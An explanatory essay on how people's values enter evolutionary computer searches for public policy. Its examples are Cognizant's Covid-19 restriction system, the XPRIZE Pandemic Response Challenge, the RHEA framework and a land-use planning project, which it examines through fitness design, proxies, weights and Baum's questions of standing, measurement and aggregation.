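# Whose values set the goal when public policies are evolved by computer

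## How a policy is evolved and where people's values enter

Evolutionary policy search is a way of designing public policies by computer. A policy here means a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as closing schools whenever infections have risen for three weeks, rather than a single decision, such as closing them next Monday. A program starts with a batch of candidate policies, most of them poor, and scores each one. It keeps those with the best scores, makes new ones by mixing and altering them, and repeats the process dozens or hundreds of times. Researchers have applied the method to pandemic restrictions, land use and the release of water from reservoirs.

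The score is called fitness, a term borrowed from biology, and someone has to define it before the first round. For a turbine blade, an early use of these methods, engineers mostly agree on what a good design does. People who live under a school closure don't agree on what makes a closure good, but someone still has to give the program a number for it.

### Situations, actions and outcomes

*Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* (Francon, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes a general version of the method, usually shortened to ESP. The group works at Cognizant, a technology company, and the University of Texas at Austin. ESP divides a decision problem into the context C, which is the situation the decision-maker faces, the actions A that the decision-maker can take, and the outcomes O that follow. In the paper's medical example, the context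 describes a patient, the actions are medications, and the outcomes are health, side effects and costs. In a pandemic, the context might be a country's last three weeks of infections, the actions the strictness of each kind of restriction, and the outcomes later infections and economic damage.

Nobody can breed policies by trying thousands of bad ones on a population. The textbook chapter *Neuroevolution of Behavior* makes the point with novel treatments and actual patients, and adds that simulating human behaviour or society in enough detail is usually out of reach as well. What organisations do have is records of past decisions and their results. ESP uses these records to train a predictor, a statistical model that takes a context and some actions and returns estimated outcomes:

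P(C, A) = O′

Training adjusts the model until its estimated outcomes O′ are as close as possible to the recorded outcomes O. The trained model captures correlations but not why an action works. According to the chapter, correlations are enough for judging strategies, though relying on them seems safest for actions that resemble those in the records.

The second model is the prescriptor, and it is the policy itself. It takes a context and returns actions:

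S(C) = A

In the ESP group's projects, the prescriptor is usually a small neural network, a chain of simple calculations governed by numbers called weights. The aim is to find the prescriptor whose actions give the largest total of predicted outcomes across all contexts and kinds of outcome, with every outcome expressed so that higher is better. Taken literally, this sum counts one unit of health the same as one unit of cost, whatever the units, and counts every context equally. When outcomes conflict, ESP's developers usually avoid equating their units by treating the outcomes as separate objectives.

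### How the search runs

No one knows the best restrictions for a given week in a given country, so the prescriptor can't be trained on examples of correct answers, as it would be in ordinary machine learning. Instead, the program searches for good prescriptors. In the default set-up of Francon and colleagues, it starts with 100 prescriptors with random weights, and each generation then goes as follows.

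1. The program runs every prescriptor on a set of contexts, passes its actions to the predictor, and takes the predicted outcomes as the prescriptor's fitness.
2. The best 10 per cent go into the next generation unchanged.
3. For the remaining places the program picks parents from the best 20 per cent by tournament, which means drawing a few at random and taking the fittest of them.
4. Two parents make a child by recombination: for each weight, the child takes the value of one parent or the other at random. Parents with weights (0.8, −1.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.5, −0.9) might produce (0.8, 0.5, −0.9).
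5. Mutation then changes some of the child's weights. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being multiplied by a random factor close to 1, so that 0.5 might become 0.53.

This process is part of a slower loop in which the developers train the predictor, evolve prescriptors against it, apply the best one in the real world, add the new results to the records, and start again. Francon and colleagues expect users in practice to treat the prescriptor's output as advice. An official may change the actions before carrying them out, and the changed actions and their results still go into the records.

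Francon and colleagues report that elements of ESP had already produced growth recipes for basil and designs for web pages that were more effective than human ones. They compared the full method with its rivals on small test problems. On an artificial task, matching actions to a wave-shaped curve, ESP settled close to the optimum within 125 trials, while evolution without a predictor and a standard learning method were still far off after 1,000. In the video game Flappy Bird, ESP learned to fly the whole course in about 80,000 games, while evolution run directly on the game never managed it in over ten times as many. They attribute this difference to the predictor smoothing over quirks of the game that would otherwise trap the search.

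A predictor's mistakes can also mislead the search, which favors whatever actions the predictor rates highly. Francon and colleagues identify this risk and counter it by regularly testing policies on the real task, which is easy with a video game. In *From Prediction to Prescription*, Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020) applied ESP to Covid-19 restrictions but had to omit that step because no government was using the system. New data still came in from what governments did on their own, but nobody tested the evolved policies.

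### Dominance and the Pareto front

With one objective, ranking candidates is simple. With two or more, the usual tool is dominance. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, give the standard definition. Let f₁, …, fₘ be the objectives, all of them to be made as small as possible. Candidate x dominates candidate y if

fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i, and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one j.

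In words, x is no worse on anything and better on something. Many pairs of candidates stand in no such relation. If one policy leads to fewer infections and another costs less, neither dominates, and the definition gives no ranking between them. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. (Strictly, the front is the set of their scores; in practice people use the word for the candidates too.)

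Miikkulainen and colleagues chose parents with NSGA-II, a widely used procedure that ranks candidates by dominance and breaks ties in favor of those in less crowded parts of the front. The run therefore ends with a range of policies, from strict ones with few predicted cases to lax ones with many, and a human decision-maker chooses among them.

This division of labour is appealing because the computer removes options that are worse in every respect, and the official makes the choice that involves values. As Emmerich and Deutz stress, dominance allows comparisons without any preference information beyond the definition of the problem. But that definition can already include many preferences, as a small invented example shows.

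Policy A closes schools at level 3, the strictest level, and the predictor estimates 100 cases. Policy B closes workplaces at level 3, and the predictor estimates 110. The two objectives are cases and cost. Cost is the sum of the closure levels, perhaps with different multipliers for different closures.

| | Predicted cases | Cost if all levels count equally | Cost if school closure counts double |
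|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (schools, level 3) | 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Policy B (workplaces, level 3) | 110 | 3 | 3 |

With equal costs per level, A and B tie on cost but A has fewer cases, so A dominates B and the search discards B. If school closure counts double, A still has fewer cases but B has a lower cost. Neither dominates the other, so the search keeps B.

A change much smaller than doubling is enough to keep B on the front. If a level of school closure costs w times as much as a level of workplace closure, A costs 3w and B costs 3. A therefore dominates B when w is 1 or less, and B stays on the front when w is above 1, even at 1.01. An official who thinks a week of lost schooling is worse than a week of closed offices would want to see B, but if the two closures are given equal costs, B won't be among the options on the front.

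Miikkulainen and colleagues assigned the same cost to each level of every restriction. Their data rate school closing and workplace closing each from 0 to 3, and their cost objective adds up the levels of eight restrictions. They use the sum as a stand-in for economic cost, acknowledge that it is approximate, and suggest replacing it with measures such as unemployment and consumer spending, developed separately for each country. Those measures would estimate economic cost better, but a child's lost schooling would still count only to the extent that it affected them.

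*Integrating ethics into infectious disease modelling* describes a real example, a study by Young and colleagues of school closures in Hong Kong. The best closure policy there also depended on the weights given to school days missed, screening costs and other outcomes.

Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling of infectious disease*, built the weights into the design of their study. They modelled vaccination in Melbourne with two age groups, under 70 and 70 or older, and tried the possible vaccination rates for each group in steps of two percentage points. (This is an exhaustive search with no evolution in it, but the score does the same job.) Their score, to be made as small as possible, is

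L = (1 − u − v) × total burden + u × inequality of infection burden + v × inequality of side effects

where burden means expected days in hospital, and inequality measures how far the two groups are from an equal burden per head. The authors define an "ethical framework" as a choice of u and v, and the best vaccination strategy changes with that choice. One extreme is instructive. With all the weight on equal side effects there is no single best strategy, because every strategy with equal side effects per head scores the same. Vaccinating nobody is one of them. The authors kept 1 per cent of the weight on total burden to break such ties.

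They also rescale each of the three terms to run from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest values their model can produce. This makes the terms comparable, but the rate at which hospital days trade against inequality then depends partly on those ranges, which nobody picked on ethical grounds.

### The points at which values enter

Weights are the most visible entry point. There are at least seven others, some of which look like purely technical settings.

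- The choice of objectives decides which outcomes matter to the search at all. Zarebski and colleagues note that models used during the Covid-19 pandemic typically counted total illness and ignored how it was distributed. A search on such a model has no reason to prefer a fair policy to an unfair one with the same total.
- A proxy replaces something that people care about with something that a computer can count. Summed strictness in place of economic harm is one case. Another, in a land-use project that *Neuroevolution of Behavior* describes, is the percentage of land changed in place of the economic cost of changing it.
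- Weights set the rate of exchange, either between objectives or, as with schools and workplaces, inside a single objective. The second kind is easy to overlook, because the finished front shows only the total.
- Constraints put some actions out of bounds. The land-use project does not let a policy touch primary vegetation or cities, on the grounds that primary vegetation cannot be replanted and that other people plan cities. Evolutionary programs usually enforce constraints by penalties, Emmerich and Deutz explain, typically large enough that a candidate which breaks a rule scores worse than any candidate which keeps it. The protected thing then has no price.
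- Fitness is normally an average over places, people and periods. Miikkulainen and colleagues averaged over 180 days and over the 20 countries with the most recorded deaths at the time. Other countries had no influence on which policies survived, and a policy could do badly in one of the 20 if it did well enough elsewhere.
- The starting candidates need not be random. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* recommends starting from existing human expertise where there is some, partly because decision-makers may accept the improvements more easily. It also means that the search begins near what current experts already favour.
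- Someone may compare candidates while the search is running. In what Emmerich and Deutz class as interactive methods, the program stops at intervals to ask a person for preferences and steers by the answers.
- The final pick from the front is the entry point that everyone recognises. Whoever makes it chooses among the survivors of all the earlier decisions.

The predictor could also be counted among the places where people's values enter. *Ethical frameworks should be applied to computational modelling of infectious disease interventions* argues that the thousands of existing transmission models contain implicit assumptions about behaviour and imply priorities among values, and that modellers should make these explicit. In a policy search, the plainest form of this problem is missing data. If no one recorded an outcome, the predictor cannot learn to estimate it, and developers who want it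 as an objective have to find a proxy or leave it out.

Officials can correct some of these decisions late and with little effort. An official who dislikes one policy on the front can choose a neighbouring one. Changing an objective, a constraint or a weight inside the cost measure means running the search again, which took about 72 hours on one computer in the Covid-19 work. The official also has to know that the setting exists, which is a larger obstacle than the computing time.

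### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Knowing where values enter leaves open whose they are. The most useful set of questions for this comes from a neighbouring debate. Some writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence have proposed that a machine should follow the combined ethical views of society, so that its designers need not impose their own. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, replies that society has no single combined view waiting to be found. Anyone who builds such a machine has to settle three things first:

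1. Standing: whose values count?
2. Measurement: by what procedure does one find out what those values are?
3. Aggregation: how do the values of many individuals become one set of values to act on?

Baum's running example is the self-driving car. A car that learns its driving style from its passengers gives standing only to them, even though other people breathe the air it pollutes. If a designer decides how the car should drive, only the designer has standing. The same is true of a developer who writes a fitness function alone, whatever their intentions.

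People's values are hard to measure because people are inconsistent. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy. Either could be taken as her true view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future against the present. The yearly discount rates ranged from −6 per cent, which means later gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, which means later gains are worth nothing. Much of that spread seems to come from differences in how the researchers measured the rates.

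The mathematical literature on aggregating people's views is long and includes well-known paradoxes about voting. Baum's most everyday example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. Those who wrote most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. This rule for combining views followed from the way Tay learned, and nobody had chosen it.

Baum argues that the three questions must be answered at the start and cannot be left to the process itself. A vote can extend the franchise, but only people who already have the vote can take part in it. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. He also thinks that designers who consult the public still make ethical decisions, though different ones. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns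 that interested parties may try to shift society's values in order to change what the machine does.

His argument concerns machines that learn ethics, and it needs some adjustment for public policy, where a health ministry or a school board already has legal authority and elections and hearings already give some people a say. A developer can fairly answer that the law decides who has standing, and that the developer's job is to serve whoever holds the office. But the law rarely specifies how much burden to assign to a level of school closure relative to a level of workplace closure, so in practice whoever writes the code chooses that number.

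Suppose the developers in the school example ask three people for w, the relative cost of closing schools, and the answers are 0.5, 1 and 3. If the developers use the median, 1, A dominates B and the search discards B. If they use the mean, 1.5, the search keeps B. But the search would discard B even using the mean if the person who answered 3 had no standing, for example because they are 15 years old, since the mean of the other two answers is 0.75. The same would happen if a differently worded question had led that person to answer 1, which would make the mean of all three about 0.83.

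## Pandemic restrictions: developers write the fitness, officials choose the trade-off

When Miikkulainen and colleagues built their Covid-19 system in the spring of 2020, they set how heavily closing schools and every other restriction would count against a policy. They left governments to decide how many infections to accept in return for how much relief from restrictions. This split is appealing because developers understand search and officials answer to voters. There is a good deal of evidence on how it worked, because the group later helped run an international contest on the same problem and evolved new policies from the entries.

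### Eight restrictions and two objectives

The records came from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database in which Oxford University researchers rated each government's policies for each day. Miikkulainen and colleagues used the eight ratings that the tracker files under closure and containment. They left out its ratings of economic support and public health measures because, they said, these affect the spread of the disease less directly. The system's policies could therefore include closing businesses but not financial support for their owners.

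Each prescriptor takes the last 21 days of a country's case history and returns a level for each of the eight restrictions. The predictor uses those levels to estimate the next day's cases. That estimate is added to the history as the newest day, and the process repeats for 180 simulated days. The first objective is the average number of predicted new cases over those days, and the second is the average of the summed levels.

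Inside the predictor, two estimates are multiplied together:

predicted growth in cases = (1 − effect of restrictions) × underlying growth

The developers required that making any restriction stricter never reduce the restrictions' effect. This was a sensible safeguard with only a few months of data, but it meant the system could never identify a restriction that backfires, such as a closure that drives people into private gatherings.

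They tested the predictor on 14 days in May 2020. Its error averaged 42 per cent of a country's actual new cases, compared with 64 per cent for the best simpler method they tried. The fitness scores relied on forecasts more than ten times as long. The group called the system a proof of concept and warned that it could not yet reliably show whether a particular country could lift a particular restriction on a particular date. Uncertainty often grew most under lax policies, because few countries had lifted their restrictions by then. Officials who worried most about the economy would therefore have been looking at the policies with the least reliable forecasts.

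### What summed strictness leaves out

The cost objective adds one point for each level of each restriction. But the tracker's scales differ in length, so the most points a restriction can add depends on how many levels the Oxford researchers happened to give it.

| Restriction | Strictest level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | all closed | 3 |
| Workplaces | all but essential ones closed | 3 |
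| Public events | compulsory cancellation | 2 |
| Gatherings | limit of 10 people or fewer | 4 |
| Public transport | closed, or off limits to most people | 2 |
| Staying at home | minimal exceptions, such as one outing a week | 3 |
| Internal movement | restrictions in force | 2 |
| International travel | ban on all regions or closed border | 4 |

By this measure, closing the border completely is worse than closing every school or confining people to their homes six days a week. Possibly nobody on the project believed this. The Oxford researchers designed their scales to record what governments did, and the developers later added up the levels to measure how bad the restrictions were.

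The sum also doesn't reflect how long a restriction has lasted or how often it changes. The twentieth week of closed schools adds as many points as the first, though a pupil can make up one lost week far more easily than half a year. Changing the rules adds no points, so closing schools fully every other week cuts their average from 3 points to 1.5. Prescriptors repeatedly produced this kind of alternation, which Miikkulainen and colleagues describe as creative and surprising. They concede that it may sound unwieldy, and they read it partly as a hint that schools might open on fewer days a week. But for a parent who has to find childcare every second week, closing schools half the time could easily be more than half the burden of closing them all the time, and the objective had no term for this.

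The sum also doesn't reflect how the burden is distributed. The same three points count for both office staff who keep working from home and street vendors who lose their income.

The group responds that economic impact is hard to measure and that the approximation already works relatively well. It does work in that the search produces a range of plausible trade-offs. But their paper does not compare summed strictness with unemployment, output or any other economic record, so it gives little reason to think that a policy with half the score does half the damage.

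### The twenty countries

The developers picked 20 countries by recorded deaths. Ten were in Europe, counting Russia, and none was in Africa. The others were the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil, Ecuador, Peru, China, India, Iran and Turkey. The choice is defensible because these countries had suffered heavily and their records held a lot of information about restrictions. But a country's recorded deaths also depend on its size, how early the virus reached it and how well it counts its dead.

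The two averages weight people differently. Miikkulainen and colleagues define the first objective as a number of new cases and don't mention dividing it by population. On that definition, an outbreak of a given intensity counts about 160 times as much in India as in Switzerland, because India has about 160 times as many people. The strictness objective isn't weighted by population, so one point of restriction counts the same in both countries, even though it binds about 160 times as many people in India. The researchers don't discuss this difference, which looks like a by-product of the units the data came in.

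A government outside the 20 could still use the finished policies, but selection would have tuned them to other places. Case history is the prescriptor's only input, so two countries whose cases grew the same way get the same restrictions, whatever their wealth, housing or age structure. The developers met a related problem with Italy in March 2020, where the model predicted that the lockdown would reduce cases much more than it did. They suggest that Italians may not yet have followed the rules strictly, and that the models may need to include local culture, economy and demographics.

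Officials in different countries could still choose different trade-offs. The developers kept the 20 most spread-out prescriptors from the final front and put them on a slider in a public demonstration. To illustrate its use for 18 May 2020, they picked number 4 for Brazil, number 6 for Iran and the laxer number 7 for the United States. For Italy, the strictest policy imposed every restriction, while the laxest lifted them all and predicted cases surged. One from the middle lifted most restrictions but kept schools and workplaces closed. An official could not use the slider to request the same number of infections with schools open.

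### A contest with a place for local costs

The paper led to the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, as IEEE Spectrum's *Can Computer Models Select the Best Public Health Interventions for COVID-19?* recounts. XPRIZE, which runs competitions with large cash prizes, held this one with Cognizant for a purse of $500,000. XPRIZE's *Challenge Guidelines* (2020) asked for intervention plans that minimise infections and economic costs. Up to 200 teams from anywhere in the world could enter if they paid $100 and certified basic technical skill. Judges had full authority to add or change criteria, and Cognizant designed the tool for the automatic part of the scoring. Cognizant's technical account of the contest, *The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge*, describes the economic goal as "the stringency (i.e. cost) of the interventions", the proxy from the first system, which contestants now had to use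 too.

The contest drew 102 teams from 23 countries, including epidemiologists, public health experts, policy experts and data scientists, according to *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024). In the first phase the teams forecast cases, and the judges chose the best to submit prescriptors in a second phase. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *NU team among finalists for global Pandemic Response Challenge* reports that 48 teams from 17 countries advanced. The 169 prescriptors in the final collection therefore came from fewer than half of the teams, and skill at forecasting had largely decided who could propose a policy.

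The contest covered 235 countries and regions and 12 kinds of restriction or measure. The four new ones were public information campaigns, testing, contact tracing and face coverings. Every prescriptor had to take a place, a period and a list of relative costs for the 12 measures, and return a schedule. Each place could have its own costs, so they could reflect local values. A region that considered a level of school closure twice as bad as a level of workplace closure could enter 2 and 1, and a well-made prescriptor would then look for schedules that closed schools less. This weighting is the number w from the earlier school example. Cognizant's results pages also let viewers compare teams under different weightings.

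The numbers could come from a health minister, a survey or a programmer, since providing a place to enter them doesn't determine who chooses them. Some values also can't be expressed in a list of 12 costs, such as protecting one group from infection before another or keeping the rules stable enough for people to follow.

### How RHEA bred the submissions

After the contest, Meyerson and colleagues (the same group at Cognizant and the University of Texas) evolved new prescriptors from the 169 submitted ones, using a framework they call RHEA, for Realizing Human Expertise through AI. The submissions included decision rules, epidemiological models and machine learning systems. A decision rule cannot be crossed with a neural network by swapping weights, so the group first trained a neural network to imitate each submission, a step known as distillation. They collected what each prescriptor had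 recommended in ten 90-day periods across all the contest's regions, which gave more than 200,000 examples per prescriptor, and adjusted each network until its recommendations were close to the original's.

The copies matched the originals fairly well but not exactly. When the group ranked the originals and the copies by predicted cases, and again by cost, the rankings correlated at about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. The group considers a much closer match unlikely because many submissions had nearly equal scores and could easily swap places.

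A toy problem from the same paper illustrates why crossing experts' policies might help. One expert scores 1 by using measures 1 and 2 in one situation, and another scores 1 by using measures 3, 4 and 5 in a different situation. Using all five measures in the first situation scores 2, and adding a sixth that neither expert used raises the score to 3. Evolution can reach that combination by crossing the two experts' policies and mutating the result. When evolution started from random policies instead, it did not reliably find the best combinations, even with only ten measures to choose from.

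For the pandemic problem, the group started with 200 networks: the 169 distilled copies and 31 random ones. They ran the search ten times, for 100 generations each. Some teams had submitted more prescriptors than others, so the group made a copy's chance of becoming a parent inversely proportional to its team's number of entries. A team with ten entries therefore had the same total chance as a team with one. This aggregation rule is fairly egalitarian, but it gives teams equal influence only over the starting material. The objectives were again predicted cases and summed strictness, over 90 days from 12 February 2021, for the 20 regions with the most deaths at that date.

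The local costs disappeared at this stage. Meyerson and colleagues trained the copies only on recommendations that the originals had made with equal costs for all 12 measures, and the networks have no input for costs. If a team had written a prescriptor that handled expensive school closures with great care, its copy would not have learned to do so. The group says that the costs were uniform and that anyone who wants to use a prescriptor in a real place should first calibrate the costs to that place. They call uniform costs "an unbiased way to demonstrate the technology". Equal costs favour no team, but they assume that one level of public information campaign burdens a society as much as one level of school closure.

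The search succeeded by its own measures. RHEA's policies dominated about 75 per cent of the policies on the front formed by the distilled copies. Evolution from random networks also sometimes beat the human policies, but it did worse than RHEA on every measure the group reports. When the group pooled all the results into one front, the vast majority of the policies on it came from RHEA. The group also traced the ancestry of those policies and found that some teams with unimpressive scores had made outsized contributions.

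RHEA's schedules used fewer kinds of restriction than the human ones, changed them more often, and more often followed a weekly rhythm. Meyerson and colleagues point out that Portugal and France had used weekly rhythms for a time, so governments can do it, though they grant that it takes some effort. But as in the first system, the cost objective included no penalty for changing restrictions, so it is unclear how much of this pattern is a discovery about epidemics and how much results from that omission.

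### Would officials choose these policies?

Meyerson and colleagues write that RHEA found "policies that decision-makers would be likely to adopt". They base this claim on the empirical R1 metric (REM), on which RHEA scores nearly 100 per cent.

REM assumes that a decision-maker has a fixed budget of strictness, c, somewhere between 0 and 34 points (34 is the total when all 12 measures are at their maximum). The group pools the policies from every method, discards the dominated ones, and assumes that the decision-maker takes the remaining policy whose strictness is closest to c. For a method m,

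REM(m) = ∫ p(c) × [1 if the policy closest to c comes from m, otherwise 0] dc

with the integral running from 0 to 34. The function p(c) says how common each budget is. The group estimated it from the strictness that governments actually had in force on the start date, and smoothed the result into a curve. If half the governments stood near 15 points and the nearest policy on the pooled front came from RHEA, RHEA would get credit for that half.

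This improves on treating all budgets as equally common, since hardly any government chose zero restrictions or the maximum. But it still doesn't show what officials would adopt.

The inferred preferences have little effect on the result. RHEA also comes out well ahead on a companion measure that treats all budgets as equally common. Its policies make up nearly the whole pooled front, so it would score high under almost any assumption about governments' budgets.

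REM also doesn't measure how much better one policy is than another. If a human team's policy at a strictness of 15 leads to 1,000 predicted cases and RHEA's leads to 999, RHEA's policy dominates, the human one drops out, and every government with that strictness budget is counted as choosing RHEA's. The score would be the same if RHEA's policy led to 100 cases. The paper has other measures that capture the size of the improvement, but its claim about adoption is based on REM.

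REM also records little about what each government preferred, because it adds the restrictions into a single sum. A government that closes all schools and all but essential workplaces and confines people to their homes has 9 points. So does one that limits gatherings to ten people, closes its borders and recommends cancelling public events, but keeps every school open. REM therefore records the same preference for both. If the second government accepted a stricter border to keep its schools open, that trade-off was probably the most important thing to know about what it valued, and the sum leaves it out.

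Even the total is a doubtful record of what a government wanted. The rules in force on 12 February 2021 reflected a country's latest wave of infections, its courts, the state of its hospitals and what its people were still willing to obey. Baum's example of an environmentalist who drives fast raises the same difficulty about inferring values from behaviour, and a government is less unified than one driver.

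It also matters whose behaviour is counted. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the distribution across all 235 places in the study. The United States accounts for 52 of these, or 22 per cent, because the list includes the country as a whole, each of the 50 states and Washington DC. If every entry counts equally, San Marino has as much influence as India, and American governors together have far more than either. The people who lived under the restrictions have influence only to the extent that their governments acted for them.

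Another problem is that this comparison estimates cases with the same predictor that RHEA's policies had evolved against for 100 generations, apparently for the same 20 regions and 90 days. A policy that exploited a mistake in that predictor would appear successful. The human teams could also study Cognizant's example predictor, but the contest guidelines had told them to expect an enhanced one that combined the best entries from the first phase. A fairer comparison would score all the policies with a predictor that was not used in the search.

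Finally, the comparison used distilled copies of the human entries. A correlation of 0.7 makes it possible that imitation made some policies worse, and if it did, RHEA beat weaker versions of them. Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2025), in award-competition slides also titled *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*, list among RHEA's merits that it can "beat all humans". The results support a narrower claim, that RHEA beat neural imitations of the entries, according to one predictor and with every measure weighted equally.

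Meyerson and colleagues had run no hands-on study with users, so no official had compared two schedules and picked one. They acknowledge this gap, the largest in their work, and call such a study a critical step that would need political and civil work quite different from computing.

### Expertise without a say in the goal

The contest gathered expertise from 23 countries, but this does not mean it gathered their values. The organisers asked every team how to get few cases at low cost, and a participant could be an expert on that question and still think it a poor one.

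Some values did come in with the entries. An epidemiologist who believes that primary schools should stay open whatever happens can write this into her prescriptor, and a faithful copy will keep them open too. But evolution selects the copy's descendants on predicted cases and summed strictness, so her rule lasts only if it helps on those measures. The data don't distinguish a rule she wrote because it works from one she wrote on principle, so evolution can remove a principled rule as readily as a mistake.

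The contest also rewarded teams for what their ideas added to the organisers' two scores. RHEA's ancestries show how much of the final front descends from each team's entries, so the judges could use that share as one of their measures of quality.

The contest needed a single definition of success, because nobody could have compared or crossed entries built to 102 different ones. This explains why Meyerson and colleagues put defining the problem first and gathering expertise second. But a health ministry or a panel of citizens, rather than a technology company and a prize organisation, could have written the definition before the contest opened.

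The group suggests that users could set their own constraints, that developers could add fairness as an objective wherever they can measure effects on subgroups, and that an oversight committee could question the measures before anyone optimises them. They also say that making sure the contributed knowledge is democratic is a much larger problem than the technical one. Their account of where RHEA would fail is less satisfying. It includes cases where experts cannot agree on how to define the situations or the available actions, but omits disagreement about which outcomes matter, which was at least as common during the pandemic.

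### What officials could do with it

In response to worries about who is in charge, Miikkulainen and colleagues say that they built the system to give officials more power, and that it leaves the choice of trade-off to those officials.

This is fair for the last step. No government had to follow the advice, and the developers built tools for questioning it. *Pandemic Resilience Use Case*, a set of Cognizant AI Labs slides that follows the project up to December 2022, describes a public dashboard that ran from May 2020. A user picked a country, a date and a balance between cases and restrictions, and saw the recommended schedule with its predicted cases and error bounds. The dashboard also had a scratchpad for changing the schedule by hand and seeing the new prediction. In one example, the rules were loosened for schools, work, staying at home and transport, and tightened for masks, testing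 and international travel. According to the slides, this did "not quite" get the same result.

The scratchpad is useful because it lets an official act on values that the objectives leave out, but it only evaluates the schedule the official types in. Finding the best schedule with the schools open would take a new run of the search. The official can use the existing search results to choose between fewer cases and fewer restrictions, but has to pursue any other goal by trial and error.

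The developers also evolved policies as readable rules, so that officials could see why the system recommended something. A typical rule compares two weighted numbers from the recent case history and, if the first is smaller, sets workplace closures at 0.92 of the maximum. An official can follow the arithmetic but won't find a reason in the rule for closing workplaces before schools, because the objectives treat the two alike.

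The project's own list of highlights shows how much this matters. In May 2020 the system advised concentrating on schools and workplaces, which meant closing schools. By September 2020 it advised concentrating on gatherings and travel and opening the schools. The change may well have been right, as the evidence on transmission was growing quickly. But the advice changed because the estimated effects on cases had changed, and the calculation left out the value of schooling both times. The economic measures that the developers had hoped for in 2020 don't seem to have reached the dashboard either. Cognizant's *AI-based Intervention Recommendations*, the explanation that accompanied it, mentions a new predictor from October 2021 and still describes the cost as a sum of strictness levels.

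### Valencia, Iceland and later

The best-documented link to a government is in Valencia, the Spanish region whose team won the contest jointly with one from Slovenia. Cognizant AI Labs report that the team was already informing government policy during the contest and had a government representative in its scientific group. IAPA's *Pandemics, analytics and politics*, an article from an Australian association of analytics professionals, likewise describes collaboration at the highest levels of government. An official who sits with the modellers can object to an objective before the search begins, when it is easier to change. It is unclear, however, what this representative changed. Cognizant AI Labs name no restriction that Valencia imposed, lifted or altered on a prescriptor's advice. The models were also the team's own, and RHEA did not yet exist as a finished system.

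The only evidence from Iceland is a line in the same slides that lists recommendations for schools in August 2021 among the project's highlights. It doesn't show who asked for them, what they were or whether anyone adopted them.

Other statements are more general. Meyerson and colleagues write that some teams were working with local governments, and that the City of Los Angeles and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, were partners in the contest. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *XPrize Names Winners of Pandemic Competition* quoted Amir Banifatemi of XPRIZE, who hoped local governments worldwide would include the methods in their emergency plans. His hope is not evidence that any government did so, and nearly all of these accounts come from people who built the systems or ran the contest.

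The forecasts had a mixed record once the dashboard was public. Cognizant AI Labs says the system predicted surges such as Delta in India in March 2021, often two weeks ahead. The lab also says the system missed the Omicron surge of December 2021 because it happened everywhere at once. A predictor that learns about one country from what has already happened in others has little relevant data when a new variant reaches all of them together.

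The 2025 award slides present RHEA with the same comparison from February 2021 and mention no trial with officials or members of the public.

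## Land use: averages, farmland and a planned role for the public

After the pandemic work, the researchers at Cognizant and the University of Texas turned to land use, together with colleagues in Munich, London and Brussels. A field that becomes forest takes up carbon, but the people who farmed it have to stop. In *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution*, Young, Francon and colleagues (2023) evolved policies that recommend how much land in each part of the world should change use. Their 2025 revision includes an objective to limit the loss of cropland.

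Averaging over places also mattered in the Covid-19 system, but in land use it largely determines what a good policy looks like, because the easiest way to get a good average is to require large changes in a few places. The land-use project is also part of a larger plan to let the public propose changes to the objectives.

### What the system can change

The system divides the world's land into grid cells a quarter of a degree on each side. A cell at the equator covers about 770 square kilometres, roughly the area of New York City. For each cell and year, the historical dataset LUH2 gives the share of land under each of eight uses: primary forest, other primary vegetation, secondary forest (growing back after logging or farming), other secondary vegetation, cropland (all crops combined), managed pasture, rangeland and cities.

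A policy is again a small neural network, evolved with ESP. It takes the eight shares, the cell's location and area, and the year, and returns new shares for the five uses other than primary vegetation and cities, which it cannot change.

The search minimizes both objectives. The first is carbon emissions from the land-use change, in tonnes of carbon per hectare, where a negative number means that the land takes up carbon. These figures come from BLUE, a model that tracks the carbon in soil and vegetation as land use changes. BLUE is too slow to run on every candidate, so the group ran it in advance on land-use changes from 1850 to 2022, trained a predictor on the results for 1851 to 2011, and kept those for 2012 to 2021 to test it. The second objective is the share of the cell's land that changes use, which stands in for cost. By this measure, a hectare of irrigated rice costs as much to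 convert as a hectare of poor grazing.

The two objectives also treat time differently than a farmer would. BLUE's figure counts in the first year all the carbon that a new forest will take up over several decades, and the system assumes that the whole change happens at once. The benefit actually arrives slowly and goes to everyone, while the farmer loses the land immediately.

During the search, the program scored each policy by its average result on a fixed random sample of cells and years from 1851 to 2011. The pool contained the same number of cells for every year, so about six in ten of the cases used to select policies date from before 1950. Young and colleagues don't mention weighting cells by area. Without such weighting, a hectare at the latitude of Oslo counts about twice as much as a hectare on the equator, because cells shrink towards the poles.

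### A better average from a few large changes

Young and colleagues compared the evolved policies with two simple rules that turn land into secondary forest, which takes up the most carbon, until a set share of the cell has changed. The Even Heuristic takes land in equal proportion from the other uses. The stronger Perfect Heuristic starts with the use that a simple linear model rates as the best to give up, then moves to the next best.

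| | Average share of land changed | Average emissions (tonnes of carbon per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Even Heuristic | 19.8% | −12 |
| Perfect Heuristic | 19.8% | −14 |
| Evolved policy | 19.7% | −18 |

On these averages, the evolved policy dominates both rules. But when the group compared it with the Perfect Heuristic case by case, the evolved policy dominated in only one of 24,204 test cases, each covering one cell in one year between 2012 and 2021.

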